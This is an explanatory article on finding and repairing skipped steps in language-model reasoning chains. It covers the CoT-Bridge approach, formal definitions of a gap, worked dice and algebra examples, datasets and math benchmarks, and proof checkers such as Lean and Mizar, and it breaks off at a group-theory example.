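# Finding and filling skipped steps in language-model reasoning chains

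## Worked solutions, training data and missing steps

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model (a program that produces text one short piece, or token, at a time) writes between a question and its answer. Worked solutions in textbooks have the same form, and developers train models on solutions written by people and by other models. Both kinds can skip steps. For example, a line may need two more lines of argument before it follows from the previous one. Since early 2025, some researchers have treated skipped steps as a defect in training data that a model can repair. They train one model to find the gaps and write the missing steps, then test whether a second model learns more from the repaired solutions.

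A *step* is one unit of a chain, usually the text between two line breaks. A *gap* is a place between two adjacent steps where needed reasoning is absent. In *Mind the Gap*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025) call a gap a "Thought Leap" and define it through a completeness test on each pair of adjacent steps. A *repair* is the set of new steps that fill a gap, and a *repair model* writes them. Xu and colleagues presented theirs, CoT-Bridge, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. A *student model* trains on the original or the repaired chains, and its test scores show whether the repair was worth making.

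### Two eight-sided dice

Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about dice. The short solution, lightly reworded, goes like this:

- Step 0 (the question). You throw two fair eight-sided dice again and again. How many throws guarantee that some sum comes up twice?
- Step 1. Each die shows a number from 1 to 8, so the smallest sum is 1 + 1 = 2 and the largest is 8 + 8 = 16.
- Step 2. By the pigeonhole principle, a guaranteed repeat takes 15 + 1 = 16 throws.
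- Step 3. The answer is 16.

The answer is right and so is every line. But the number 15 in Step 2 comes from nowhere, and the pigeonhole principle appears by name only. The full chain keeps the original steps and adds two:

- Step 0. The question, as before.
- Bridge 1. The pigeonhole principle applies here: if n items go into m containers and n is larger than m, at least one container holds more than one item.
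- Step 1. The sums run from 2 to 16.
- Bridge 2. The possible sums are the whole numbers from 2 to 16, which makes 16 − 2 + 1 = 15 of them.
- Step 2. By the pigeonhole principle, a guaranteed repeat takes 15 + 1 = 16 throws.
- Step 3. The answer is 16.

A reader could get Bridge 2 wrong, though it looks trivial, because subtracting 2 from 16 gives 14, which is one too few when the count includes both ends. Xu and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, to grade the two chains out of ten. It gave the short one 7 and the full one 10, and its explanation for the lower mark mentioned only the missing count, not the unstated principle. The example therefore has two gaps by the researchers' count and perhaps one by the model's. A stricter reader could find a third, since even the full chain never states that the throws are the items and the sums are the containers. The researchers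 include that step in a very similar solution about coloured balls, which they use to show how they built their training data.

### How a model learns from worked solutions

Supervised fine-tuning starts from a model that can already continue text and trains it further to reproduce given solutions. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, define the quantity that training makes as small as possible over whole solutions. Token by token, it comes to

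$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i} \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(s_{i,t} \mid x_i, s_{i,1}, \dots, s_{i,t-1})$$

Here i indexes the examples and t the tokens within a solution, x is a question, s is its solution (the reasoning and then the answer), and θ is the model's adjustable parameters. The probability of a whole solution is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the question and the solution's earlier tokens. The logarithm turns that product into the inner sum, with one term per token. Failing to predict the question adds nothing to the loss, which covers only the response, as Ding, Shi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unleashing LLM Reasoning Capability via Scalable Question Synthesis from Scratch*.

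The formula helps show why a gap might matter. On the short dice chain, training raises the probability of "15 + 1" at a point where the text so far contains a 2 and a 16 but no count. A student that can do the count without writing it out loses nothing, but one that can't is trained to produce a number it has no way to derive, and the loss doesn't distinguish between the two.

Training on solutions written by another model, usually a stronger one, is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's text. Developers often add a filter called rejection sampling, in which the teacher writes several solutions per question and only those with the correct final answer stay in the dataset. The filter removes many wrong solutions but keeps those that skip steps and still reach the correct answer. The short dice chain, for example, would pass because it ends in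 16, like the full one.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers needs no written solutions. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and the update makes successful attempts more likely. Xu and colleagues ran this stage after fine-tuning, with four attempts per problem, on 17,000 problems whose answers are whole numbers. If the reward depends only on the answer, a chain with a gap gets the same reward as a complete chain that reaches the same answer.

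A process reward model scores each step of a solution for correctness, here between 0 and 1. Researchers use these models to grade repairs, which is reasonable but limited, because a step that looks right can score high even when something is missing before it.

### Where one step ends

Finding gaps in a reasoning chain requires first dividing it into steps. The vast majority of published work starts a new step at every blank line, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a paper on locating defects in long chains. This rule has a precedent in PRM800K, a dataset of human judgments on individual steps that Lightman and colleagues built in 2023. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites PRM800K to defend the rule but acknowledges that direct validation of any such rule remains limited.

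Two checks suggest that blank lines are a decent but imperfect guide to where the thought shifts. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) labelled the kinds of mental process in model-written chains and found exactly one kind in 82.2% of the segments separated by blank lines. Hwang and colleagues sampled 200 blank lines from each of two datasets and had three language models judge whether the meaning shifted there. It shifted at 33.5% and 28.0% of the blank lines, compared with 2.5% and 1.0% of comparison points inside a step. A shift was therefore much more likely at a blank line than inside a step, but most blank lines fell in the middle of a continuing thought.

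*TRACES* (2026) lists four families of methods for cutting a chain into steps (by token or sentence, by paragraph, by special markers that the model emits, and by asking a model to do the cutting) and finds no consensus on what a step is. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, treat every sentence as a step. This makes the steps finer but leaves more units to process. On 100 chains in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, cutting by sentence raised the average number of units from 111.7 to 182.3. *StepWiser* (2025) starts a new unit wherever the purpose of the reasoning changes, for example from solving for a variable to verifying the answer.

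The rule for splitting a solution into steps changes which gaps exist. Xu and colleagues split one of their datasets at every line break and another only at blank lines. In their layout, Step 1 of the dice solution takes up three lines, an introduction followed by the minimum and the maximum as bullet points, so the first rule would make it three steps and the second makes it one. *Reasoning Jury* splits at a blank line only if it follows a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. Step 1 ends in "= 16" with no full stop, so this rule would merge Steps 1 and 2. The missing count of sums would then fall inside a step, and a method that checks only for gaps between steps would miss it.

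### Why authors leave steps out

Xu and colleagues attribute missing steps to expertise. People who know a subject well omit what seems trivial to them, often without noticing, and the omitted step may be the one a learner lacks. Their conference slides for *Mind the Gap* describe such steps as "clear to humans but difficult for models". People also skip steps for brevity. *Chain of Draft* (2025), which proposes a terse style of prompting, observes that people working through a problem write down only the essential intermediate results. A finished solution also rarely records how its author found it. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) notes that human solutions often put conclusions before the steps that support them, whereas model-written ones tend to show intermediate steps as they emerge.

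That last paper also gives a reason to think that missing steps aren't the only problem. Its human-written solutions to 50 problems were about 3,000 tokens each and explained the reasoning in deliberate detail. Models trained on them still scored much lower than models trained on a reasoning model's output. The paper suggests that differences in style may be the cause.

Expertise can't fully explain the missing steps, because models wrote many of the solutions. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo generated all the answers in one of the two datasets that Xu and colleagues repair. Some omissions are deliberate. *Zipping the Thought* (2026), a study of compressed training data, used a model to shorten solutions to between a third and a sixth of their length by merging adjacent steps.

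### Errors, unanswerable questions and silent reasoning

A gap is different from a mistake. Someone who counted 14 sums and answered 15 would have made a mistake, and adding more explanation would not correct the answer. Chen and colleagues, who built a tool for diagnosing faulty chains, distinguish factual errors, such as dating the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope to 1992 instead of 1990, from logical errors, where a step does not follow from its stated premises. Logical errors are close to omissions, since a step can fail to follow just because a premise was left out. Readers notice the effect in either case. One of the nine experienced users in Chen and colleagues' preliminary survey complained that some steps "make abrupt jumps".

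Sometimes the missing piece belongs to the question. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Thinking Enhances Missing Information Detection in Large Language Models*, give a simple case. John bought some apples and gave 3 to Mary; how many did he have originally? Nobody can tell. If the question adds that he now has 5 left, the answer is 8. Their definition is that the available information A does not yield the goal G until someone adds a further set of premises M:

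$$A \cup M \vdash G$$

The sign ⊢ means that the right-hand side can be derived from the left by valid reasoning. Filling a skipped step requires no new facts about the situation. The count of 15 follows from the dice question itself, and the pigeonhole principle is general mathematics. If the number of sides on the dice had been missing from the question, no bridge could have supplied it.

The hardest distinction to apply is between a gap in the text and a gap in the reasoning. A model that writes "15 + 1 = 16" straight after Step 1 may have counted the sums in its internal computation, or it may have copied the form of similar solutions, and the written chain is the same either way. Hwang and colleagues argue that capable models fill in missing steps from their own knowledge. If so, the written chain can be incomplete even when the reasoning behind it is sound.

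### Datasets and tests

Three collections of mathematical problems with solutions recur in this research:

- MetaMathQA has 395,000 examples. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *MetaMath*, made it by having GPT-3.5-Turbo rephrase, reverse and re-solve the training questions of two older datasets, GSM8K and MATH, and keeping solutions with correct answers.
- NuminaMath-CoT has about 860,000 problems, from Chinese school exercises to olympiads. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) describes how its makers scanned, translated and reformatted material from exam papers and forums; the wider collection also includes synthetic problems, as *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) notes.
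- ScaleQuestMath has 1 million problems, and models wrote both the questions and the solutions. For each question Ding and colleagues generated five solutions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

The usual measure of a student model is accuracy, the percentage of test problems with a correct final answer. Three of the tests are:

- GSM8K: 1,319 grade-school word problems, which take between 2 and 8 steps to solve.
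- MATH500: 500 problems from MATH, a dataset of high-school competition mathematics.
- AMC23: 40 problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions.

AMC23 has only 40 problems, so each is worth 2.5 percentage points, and gains there should be treated with caution even though Xu and colleagues average over four outputs per problem. The other two tests, GSM8K and MATH500, are too easy for stronger models. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) dropped GSM8K because its models already scored close to the maximum, and a 32-billion-parameter model scored about 94% on MATH500 in experiments by Hwang and colleagues. The tests can still distinguish between small student models. Xu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter student started at 18% on MATH500, and their 1.5-billion-parameter student started at 48%.

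Xu and colleagues report that gaps in the training solutions harm such students and that filling the gaps raises their scores. Hwang and colleagues instead cut the middle out of long reasoning chains, and students trained on the shortened chains did slightly better on average than students trained on the complete ones. The dispute is over whether missing steps are defects to repair or whether a good enough student can supply them itself.

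## A gap as a failed test between two adjacent steps

Xu and colleagues turn their completeness test into a formal definition of a gap. To their knowledge, they were the first to formalise skipped steps in chains of thought.

### The definition

The definition starts from an ideal complete chain for a question Q:

$$C^* = (Q, s^*_1, s^*_2, \dots, s^*_m)$$

The star marks a step of the ideal chain, and m is the number of steps after the question. A completeness function V takes two adjacent steps and returns True or False. Xu and colleagues describe it as capturing whether the move between them is "sufficiently detailed and logically sound". In the ideal chain every move passes:

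$$V(Q, s^*_1) = \text{True}, \qquad V(s^*_i, s^*_{i+1}) = \text{True} \ \text{ for all } i \in [1, m-1]$$

An actual chain is C = (s₀, s₁, ..., sₙ), where s₀ is another name for the question. The definition covers chains that successfully derive an answer, A. Such a chain has a gap between two steps whenever

$$V(s_k, s_{k+1}) = \text{False}$$

Xu and colleagues take a failed test as a sign that the chain lacks at least one necessary step at that point. They write the missing steps as

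$$S'_{\text{miss}} = (s'_{k.1}, s'_{k.2}, \dots, s'_{k.j}), \qquad j \ge 1$$

where k gives the position of the gap and j the number of steps that belong in it. The missing steps have to satisfy three conditions:

- The move into the sequence is complete: V(sₖ, s′ₖ.₁) = True.
- Every move inside the sequence is complete: V(s′ₖ.ᵢ, s′ₖ.ᵢ₊₁) = True for every i from 1 to j − 1.
- The move out of the sequence is complete: V(s′ₖ.ⱼ, sₖ₊₁) = True.

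To repair a chain, a repair model first finds every k at which V is False. For each such k, it then writes a missing sequence S′ₘᵢₛₛ and inserts it to give sₖ ⊕ S′ₘᵢₛₛ ⊕ sₖ₊₁, where ⊕ joins pieces of text end to end.

### The dice chain in symbols

The short dice solution has three steps after the question, so n = 3.

| Symbol | In the dice example |
| --- | --- |
| s₀, or Q | How many throws of two eight-sided dice guarantee a repeated sum? |
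| s₁ | The sums run from 2 to 16. |
| s₂ | By the pigeonhole principle, it takes 15 + 1 = 16 throws. |
| s₃ | The answer is 16. |
| A | 16 |
| V(s₀, s₁) | False |
| V(s₁, s₂) | False |
| V(s₂, s₃) | True |
| s′₀.₁ | Bridge 1, which states the pigeonhole principle |
| s′₁.₁ | Bridge 2, which counts 16 − 2 + 1 = 15 possible sums |

Each of the two missing sequences has a single step (j = 1), so there are no moves within them to test. The moves into and out of these steps give four new tests, and V(s₂, s₃) carries over from the short chain. If all five tests return True, the repaired chain is a C* with m = 5.

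The False for V(s₀, s₁) is a bit odd, because anyone who reads that the dice have eight sides can work out that the sums run from 2 to 16. The derivation of Step 1 is complete, but the chain gives no reason for looking at the range. Bridge 1 supplies one by announcing a plan, though the principle it states isn't used until Step 2, three steps later. A failed test can therefore point to a missing plan as well as a missing derivation. Such additions are common. When Xu and colleagues sorted CoT-Bridge's insertions by position, those that open a chain and set out its starting point or strategy made up 32% of the total in MetaMathQA and 43% in NuminaMath-CoT.

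### What a pairwise test makes easy

The definition's main advantage is that it separates completeness from correctness. The short dice chain fails V twice, although no line in it is false. Xu and colleagues describe completeness as complementary to factual accuracy, which researchers study more often.

Repairs are also local. Inserting j steps between sₖ and sₖ₊₁ replaces one adjacent pair with j + 1 new ones and leaves every other pair unchanged, so it doesn't affect whether those other pairs pass. Different people could therefore repair different gaps independently and in any order. If every repair meets the three conditions, the whole chain passes V and is complete in the same sense as C*. Each test also takes little work because it involves only two steps, however long the chain is.

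Some reasoning can be checked one pair of adjacent steps at a time. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) presents ProofGrid, a set of tests built on proofs that a program can check. In its equational proofs, each line is a formula made by replacing parts of the previous line according to cited equations. Each line contains the whole current state of the argument, so a checker needs only two adjacent lines and the list of equations to decide whether a move is right. The steps in written solutions to mathematical problems are rarely this self-contained.

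### Steps that rely on earlier lines

The small cases that follow, and the arguments built on them, are analysis; none of them comes from Xu and colleagues' paper.

This definition can find a gap in a solution that nobody would call incomplete. Suppose the solution has the lines "x = 3", "y = 4", and "x + y = 7". When V tests the move from the second line to the third, it receives only those two lines. "y = 4" alone doesn't justify "x + y = 7", so the test fails.

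No insertion can close this gap. Suppose the repair is the line "x = 3 and y = 4". The move into that line starts from "y = 4", which contains nothing about x, so that move fails as well. Every other attempt runs into the same trouble, for a general reason. Consider only the soundness part of V, and let it be True when the later step follows logically from the earlier one together with general mathematics. Logical consequence is transitive, so the three conditions together imply

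$$s_k \vdash s'_{k.1} \vdash \dots \vdash s'_{k.j} \vdash s_{k+1} \quad \Rightarrow \quad s_k \vdash s_{k+1}$$

A missing sequence can satisfy the conditions and repair the gap only if sₖ₊₁ already follows from sₖ and the chain just doesn't show how. The move from Step 1 to Step 2 of the dice solution qualifies, because there are 15 whole numbers from 2 to 16.

Real solutions often avoid this problem by repeating facts where later steps need them. In its full wording, Bridge 1 opens by restating the question almost word for word, Step 1 reintroduces the two eight-sided dice, and Step 3 repeats what the 16 throws guarantee. But for a solution to pass a strictly pairwise test, every step would have to contain everything that any later step uses, which is manageable over four lines but impractical over a hundred.

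Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, drop the assumption that a step depends on its neighbour. They give each step sᵢ a set of premises Pᵢ, which can come from anywhere earlier in the chain, and a function F that equals 1 when a step is verifiable from the steps supplied. The premises must be enough to verify the step, and none of them can be superfluous:

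$$F(s_i \mid P_i) = 1, \qquad F(s_i \mid P_i \setminus \{s_j\}) = 0 \ \text{ for all } s_j \in P_i$$

Under this definition, "x + y = 7" has two premises, "x = 3" and "y = 4", and nothing is wrong with it. In the full dice chain, the premises of Step 2 are Bridge 1 and Bridge 2. Step 1 is not needed because Bridge 2 repeats the range. A checker who knows the pigeonhole principle doesn't need Bridge 1 either, so F depends on the checker's background knowledge even though the notation doesn't show it.

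Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether a language model finds the premises better when it sees all the earlier steps at once or when it is asked about each one separately. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of selected premises that are right with the share of true premises found. On correct solutions to GSM8K problems, GPT-4o's F1 was 91.5 when it saw all the steps and 85.6 when it was asked about pairs. On incorrect solutions, the scores were 89.7 and 78.3. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 78.6 with all the steps and 54.6 with pairs on solutions with planted errors. When asked about pairs, the models tended to select steps that mattered only indirectly. Finding premises differs from applying V, and the reference labels came mostly from another model, OpenAI's o1-preview. Still, the result is evidence that looking at two steps in isolation is a poor way to judge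 how the steps of a solution depend on one another.

### False steps

V returns one verdict for both detail and soundness. Suppose the question is "If 2x = 10, what is x + 1?" and the solution has the lines "2x = 10", "x = 4" and "x + 1 = 6". The answer is right because the second error cancels the first. Both moves fail V, as they should. By definition, a failure indicates that necessary steps are missing, but none are missing here, because by the transitivity argument no sound sequence leads from 2x = 10 to x = 4. The fix is to change the 4 to a 5, which is impossible in a task that allows only insertions. A repair model that treats the failure as a gap can only write a justification for something false.

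The requirement that a chain "successfully derives" its answer might exclude such cases. If it means only that the final answer is right, it doesn't exclude the example. If it means that every line is sound, someone has to check soundness before applying the definition, and V then needs to test only for detail.

People who check proofs usually distinguish errors from gaps in justification. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system for International Mathematical Olympiad problems that uses a language model as a verifier. The verifier must classify every issue as either a "Critical Error" or a "Justification Gap". Critical errors include miscalculations, such as 2 + 3 = 6, and fallacies, such as inferring A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D. A single True or False label would not be enough, because the verifier responds differently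 to each kind of issue. After a critical error, it must not check any further steps that rely on the error. For a justification gap, it explains what the justification lacks.

CoT-Bridge's training format has the same limitation. The model can list missing steps or reply that there are none, but it has no way to report a move that no added step could justify. Arkoudas and Batzoglou allow for this case in a ProofGrid task where a model has to name the equations that justify each line of a proof. If a line contains an error and no equations justify it, the correct output is an empty set.

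A pairwise V also passes mistakes that follow correctly from earlier mistakes. If "x = 4" is wrong, the next line "x + 1 = 5" is false but still follows from it. Mukherjee and colleagues call this an accumulation error, meaning a step that is valid in itself but has a false premise. V fails only where an error is introduced, which is useful because the correction belongs there, but a long run of false lines can follow without being flagged. Models find these errors hard to spot even with the whole solution in view. On GSM8K solutions with wrong answers, GPT-4o correctly labelled 13% of accumulation errors when it judged each step against the full context. The figure rose to 45% when GPT-4o first identified each step's premises and a search along those links then flagged valid steps with faulty premises.

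### Many repairs for one gap

Bridge 2 gets to 15 by computing 16 − 2 + 1. Listing the sums from 2 to 16 and counting them would also work, as would observing that there are 16 whole numbers from 1 to 16 and that no throw gives a sum of 1. All of these meet the three conditions, which is reasonable because a solution can have many good explanations. ProofGrid's gap-filling task for equations likewise allows any valid path between two lines, not just the original one. So the phrase "the missing steps" is slightly misleading, and comparing a repair with one reference text can undervalue a good alternative.

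Padding is more of a problem. If a step can follow from an exact copy of itself, then V(s₁, s₁) = True, and the sequence

$$(s_1,\ s_1,\ s_1,\ \text{Bridge 2})$$

is a valid repair of the second gap in the dice chain. So is a sequence with three hundred copies. Xu and colleagues call the missing steps "necessary" in their description, but none of the three conditions enforces that. They do care about padding in practice. They worry that redundant text could teach a student model to repeat itself, and they leave some chains whole in the repair model's training data so that it learns when to add nothing. The preference for short repairs comes from how they built the system and isn't part of the definition.

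One could also require that removing any inserted step makes at least one move fail. This rules out the copies of Step 1, since removing them makes no move fail. It doesn't identify a single best repair, because the subtraction and the count from 1 to 16 both meet this requirement.

Another way to test whether a step is necessary is to measure its effect on the outcome. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats a good chain as both sufficient (its steps cover and support the conclusion) and necessary (it contains only indispensable steps). The method estimates how much steps influence the outcome when the chain changes, then adds missing steps and removes redundant ones. Unlike the three conditions, this approach limits the chain's length, but it can classify the same step differently. For example, a capable model may reach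 16 with or without Bridge 2, which makes Bridge 2 dispensable for that model even if a student couldn't follow the solution without it.

### How small a step has to be

Bridge 2 computes 16 − 2 + 1 = 15 in one step. Under a stricter V, the chain would need separate steps for 16 − 2 = 14 and 14 + 1 = 15. Under an even stricter V, it would need an explanation of why counting both ends means adding 1, and then of why subtraction gives the distance between two numbers rather than how many numbers are in the range.

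A reader can ask for more detail even after all the arithmetic is written out. Suppose a chain contains "P" and "if P then Q", and concludes "Q". A very strict reader might want the chain to state the principle behind this step: "if P is true, and if P implies Q, then Q is true". The conclusion then rests on three lines instead of two, and the reader can ask for the principle that connects those three to Q. Each added principle allows the same request, so at some point the reader has to accept a step without further argument.

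The definition therefore depends on a smallest acceptable step, which the phrase "sufficiently detailed" doesn't specify. If every step can be broken down further and V fails any step that can be, no chain passes, and the ideal chain C* does not exist. But a combinatorics teacher might accept the jump from "2 to 16" to "15 + 1". Under the teacher's V, the short dice chain has no second gap, and perhaps no gaps at all.

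Formal logic defines the smallest allowed step, but this makes proofs long. One proof system in ProofGrid, a Hilbert calculus, has three patterns for axioms and one rule of inference, which takes you from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved five of the simplest problems that Arkoudas and Batzoglou set in this system, with proofs of 9 to 59 steps. Proofs of the same formula can still differ, as when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used 25 steps for a formula that Gemini proved in 9.

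### What took the place of V in the experiments

Xu and colleagues give no procedure for computing V, whether a program, a prompt or a guide for human raters. In their conference slides, they list as a challenge that "designing a completeness evaluation function is difficult", and they call ideal completeness "a theoretical concept". They instead used ScaleQuestMath as an approximation of the ideal, deleted steps from its solutions, and trained CoT-Bridge to find the gaps and restore the missing text. Their experiments therefore treat V as False wherever they deleted a step.

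In their example, the question is how many balls you must remove from a bowl of 6 blue, 7 red and 4 black balls to be sure of two of the same colour. They removed the statement of the pigeonhole principle from the full solution, and later the explanation that, after one ball of each colour, the next must match one already drawn. A reader would notice both gaps. Without the principle, the words "containers" and "items" appear in the solution for no apparent reason.

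Deletion gives the same labels as V only if the original solution was complete and every deleted step was necessary, and neither is guaranteed. The slides describe ScaleQuestMath's structure as "relatively complete", so some of its solutions probably have natural gaps, which are labeled as complete moves. Deletion can also produce a gap label where no necessary step is missing. For example, the solution about the balls ends with a line that computes 3 + 1 = 4 and then a line that gives the final answer as 4. If the researchers had deleted the computation, the label would have been a gap, even though many readers would have gone straight from "after three balls, the next one must match" to "the answer is 4".

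CoT-Bridge also receives more information than V does, because its input is the entire incomplete solution, including the question. It returns all the gap positions and missing steps in one response. It can use "x = 3" when judging "x + y = 7", which removes the problem of lost history. But its judgment of one pair may then depend on any other step in the solution, so repairs are no longer independent in the working system.

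The prompt doesn't specify a level of detail or a student. It has the model act as a mathematics teacher and write missing steps with "necessary explanations and equations". In practice the level comes from the training data, so a solution counts as complete if it is about as detailed as a typical ScaleQuestMath solution. That level could suit a small student model, but nothing in the definition gives a reason to expect that.

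DeepSeek-R1's grades for the dice chains come closest to a direct judgment of completeness. The grading instructions cover understanding of the problem, planning, logical coherence, detail and support for the conclusion. But each grade applies to a whole chain, whereas V is supposed to judge each move.

### An amended definition

Two changes deal with much of this. V should receive the whole history of the chain, Hₖ = (s₀, s₁, ..., sₖ), instead of the last step alone. It should also receive a standard R, which states what the intended reader already knows and how large a move that reader accepts in one step. There is then a gap after step k, relative to R, when

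$$V(H_k, s_{k+1}; R) = \text{False}$$

A repair is a sequence in which each new step passes given everything before it, and after which the original next step passes too:

$$V\big((H_k, s'_{k.1}, \dots, s'_{k.i-1}),\ s'_{k.i};\ R\big) = \text{True} \ \text{ for all } i \in [1, j]$$

$$V\big((H_k, s'_{k.1}, \dots, s'_{k.j}),\ s_{k+1};\ R\big) = \text{True}$$

The earlier cases then come out as follows.

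| Move | V on the pair alone | V with history and a standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "y = 4" to "x + y = 7" | False | True for anyone who can add 3 and 4 |
| "2x = 10" to "x = 4" | False | False for every sound standard |
| "x = 4" to "x + 1 = 6" | False | True for a reader who goes back to 2x = 10 and solves it |
| "The sums run from 2 to 16" to "15 + 1" | Depends on an unstated level of detail | False for a reader who needs to see the count and the principle, True for one who doesn't |

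Including the history fully solves the problem with "x + y = 7". The standard doesn't determine the correct step size, but it makes the choice explicit. Two people who disagree about the dice chain can see that they have different readers in mind, and experiments can test which reader best resembles a given student model. *Learning What to Learn* (2026) already uses both the history and the standard in a prompt. A model scores how much connecting material is missing between all the prior reasoning and the current step, for a reader identified as a small language model.

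Using the full history also causes problems. In the third row of the table, "x + 1 = 6" passes because it follows from 2x = 10, even though the line just before it, x = 4, is false. The equations 2x = 10 and x = 4 contradict each other, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a purely logical test with the full history would pass every line after the first mistake. The obvious fix is to leave failed steps out of the history, which requires testing the chain in order.

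Testing each move against the full history also makes repairs depend on one another. For a reader who doesn't know the pigeonhole principle, the gap before Step 2 needs two added lines, but only the count of sums if Bridge 1 is already in place near the start. An early repair can shorten or remove a later one, so the number of gaps depends on the order of repair. Working from left to right makes sense because each test then uses a history that is already repaired. But for a chain of 100 steps, testing against the full history means reading 5,150 steps, counting repeats, compared with 200 for adjacent pairs.

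More context can also make a model a worse judge. Mukherjee and colleagues asked models to label each step as correct, wrong or an accumulation error. On GSM8K solutions, GPT-4o's average accuracy was 68.5% with the full context and 79.8% when it first selected the relevant premises. Selecting premises first made some models less accurate on correct solutions. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on these fell from 92% to 65%, and in a repair system, wrongly flagging a correct step could lead to a pointless insertion. Whoever applies V should have access to the history, but it may be better to choose the relevant lines first than to judge a step against everything.

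The amended V still tests soundness and level of detail together. Splitting it into two functions, S and D, would fix that. S would be True when the next step follows from the history, and D would be True when the move to that step is small enough for the reader in R.

$$\text{error: } S(H_k, s_{k+1}) = \text{False}$$

$$\text{gap: } S(H_k, s_{k+1}) = \text{True} \ \text{ and } \ D(H_k, s_{k+1}; R) = \text{False}$$

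Only gaps would go to a repair model.

Padding gets worse with the full history. Suppose the remark that 15 = 3 × 5 is inserted after Bridge 2. A pairwise V might reject the next step, because the remark doesn't mention sums of dice. With the full history, the next step can still follow from steps before the remark, so V accepts any number of true but unnecessary observations. The extra condition against removable steps is therefore more important in the amended version than in the original.

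A program can decide S exactly for a proof in a formal language. For a solution in ordinary prose, a person or a model has to judge S and D, and two judges given the same history and written standard may still disagree about whether "15 + 1" needs a line before it.

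## A gap as a conclusion that does not follow from what is stated

A gap can also be defined as a step that does not follow from all the statements before it taken together, with a program doing the check. The completeness test V covers only two adjacent steps and depends on the judgment of whoever applies it, whereas two people who run the same program on the same proof get the same result.

### Holes in formal proofs

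Lean is a language for writing proofs, with a program that checks them. Its keyword "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), which examines whether models translate logic problems faithfully, uses the keyword in its prompt. The premises in the prompt's example are that the cat is blue and that anyone who is blue is nice. The model has to write in Lean the claim that the cat is nice, with "sorry" where the proof should go. The keyword marks the gap explicitly, and a repair replaces it with a proof, which here applies the second premise to the cat. The repair is right exactly when Lean accepts it, so nobody has to compare it with a reference text.

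Checking a proof can be very simple if each line takes only a small step. Alama and Kahle note in *Checking proofs* that each line in a Hilbert calculus only has to be an assumption, an axiom or the result of applying the single rule to earlier lines. If someone deletes a line that a later one depends on, the check fails at the later line.

Alama and Kahle compare two proofs that an object lies in the symmetric difference of sets X and Y exactly when it is in one of them but not both. A fully written-out proof takes 44 lines. In Mizar, a proof language designed to read somewhat like ordinary mathematics, the proof has three steps: name the variables, apply one definition, and apply another. Mizar's checker computes most of the rest. So even a machine-checked proof can omit a lot, and Alama and Kahle treat each omission as a search problem that a program can solve. Whether an omission is acceptable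 then depends on how much searching the program is allowed to do.

### Obvious inferences

The logician Martin Davis proposed a limit on that search in 1981. As Alama and Kahle restate it, a conclusion is an "obvious" consequence of some assumptions if it can be proved from them using each general statement for at most one choice of values. After those values are filled in, the proof may use only light logical reasoning.

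Suppose the assumptions are that 0 is even and that, for every x, if x is even then so is x + 2. The conclusion "2 is even" is obvious because it uses the general statement only once, with x = 0. Reaching "4 is even" requires using the statement twice, with x = 0 and then x = 2, so that conclusion is not obvious. Adding "2 is even" as an intermediate step splits the inference into two obvious ones.

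Piotr Rudnicki developed the idea for proof checkers in a 1987 paper, which Alama and Kahle quote at length. Rudnicki compared using a checker to a discussion in which one person admits to not seeing why a conclusion follows, then agrees after more explanation. When a checker rejects a step, the step may still be valid. The checker just failed to certify it. With Hₖ again for the history and B for a prover of bounded power, this gives a definition of a gap:

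$$H_k \vDash s_{k+1} \quad \text{but} \quad H_k \nvdash_B s_{k+1}$$

The first half means that the next step follows, and the second means that B can't find a proof within its limits. The second half is essential. Without a bound on the prover, the short dice solution would be complete, since the count of 15 sums follows from the question.

Davis's definition is harder to apply than to state because someone has to find the right values. In *Unique substitution*, a message to the Mizar mailing list, Rudnicki (2004) explains that the 1987 test simplified Davis's definition by looking for cases where the problem forces a single choice. Andrzej Trybulec, who created Mizar, objected in the same exchange that there are usually several candidates.

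Mizar uses a fast checker with limited power. According to TPTP's *Mizar Proof Structure*, the checker is meant to accept inferences that are neither too strong nor too simple for people to understand, and authors must break up anything more complicated. If its methods fail, the checker stops without attempting a complete search, according to *Reimplementing Mizar in Rust* (2023). Authors also can't cite more than 25 earlier statements in one step, a limit that exists only to keep checking fast, according to *Improving legibility of natural deduction proofs is not trivial* (2014).

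Alama and Kahle show how much the bound matters. They start with three lemmas about sets and prove that if X is a subset of Y, then X is a subset of the union of Z and Y. Mizar's checker requires the intermediate steps and rejects every attempt to shorten the proof. When the checker may use two general premises per step instead of one, the proof shrinks to a single line, and one of the three lemmas is no longer needed. That line uses each remaining lemma once, so it seems to satisfy Davis's definition, and Mizar's ordinary limit is stricter.

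One prover's steps don't match another's one-to-one, either. In *Escape to Mizar from ATPs*, Alama (2012) translated proofs found by the automatic prover E into Mizar. One Mizar line could combine many of E's steps, but a single use of resolution, E's main rule, often needed more than one line.

### A worked example

A group is a set with an associative multiplication, an identity element e (multiplying by e changes nothing) and an inverse for every element. Suppose that xx = e for every x in some group, and that a solution has these two lines:

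1. (ab)(ab) = e, which is the assumption applied to ab.
2. Therefore ab = ba.

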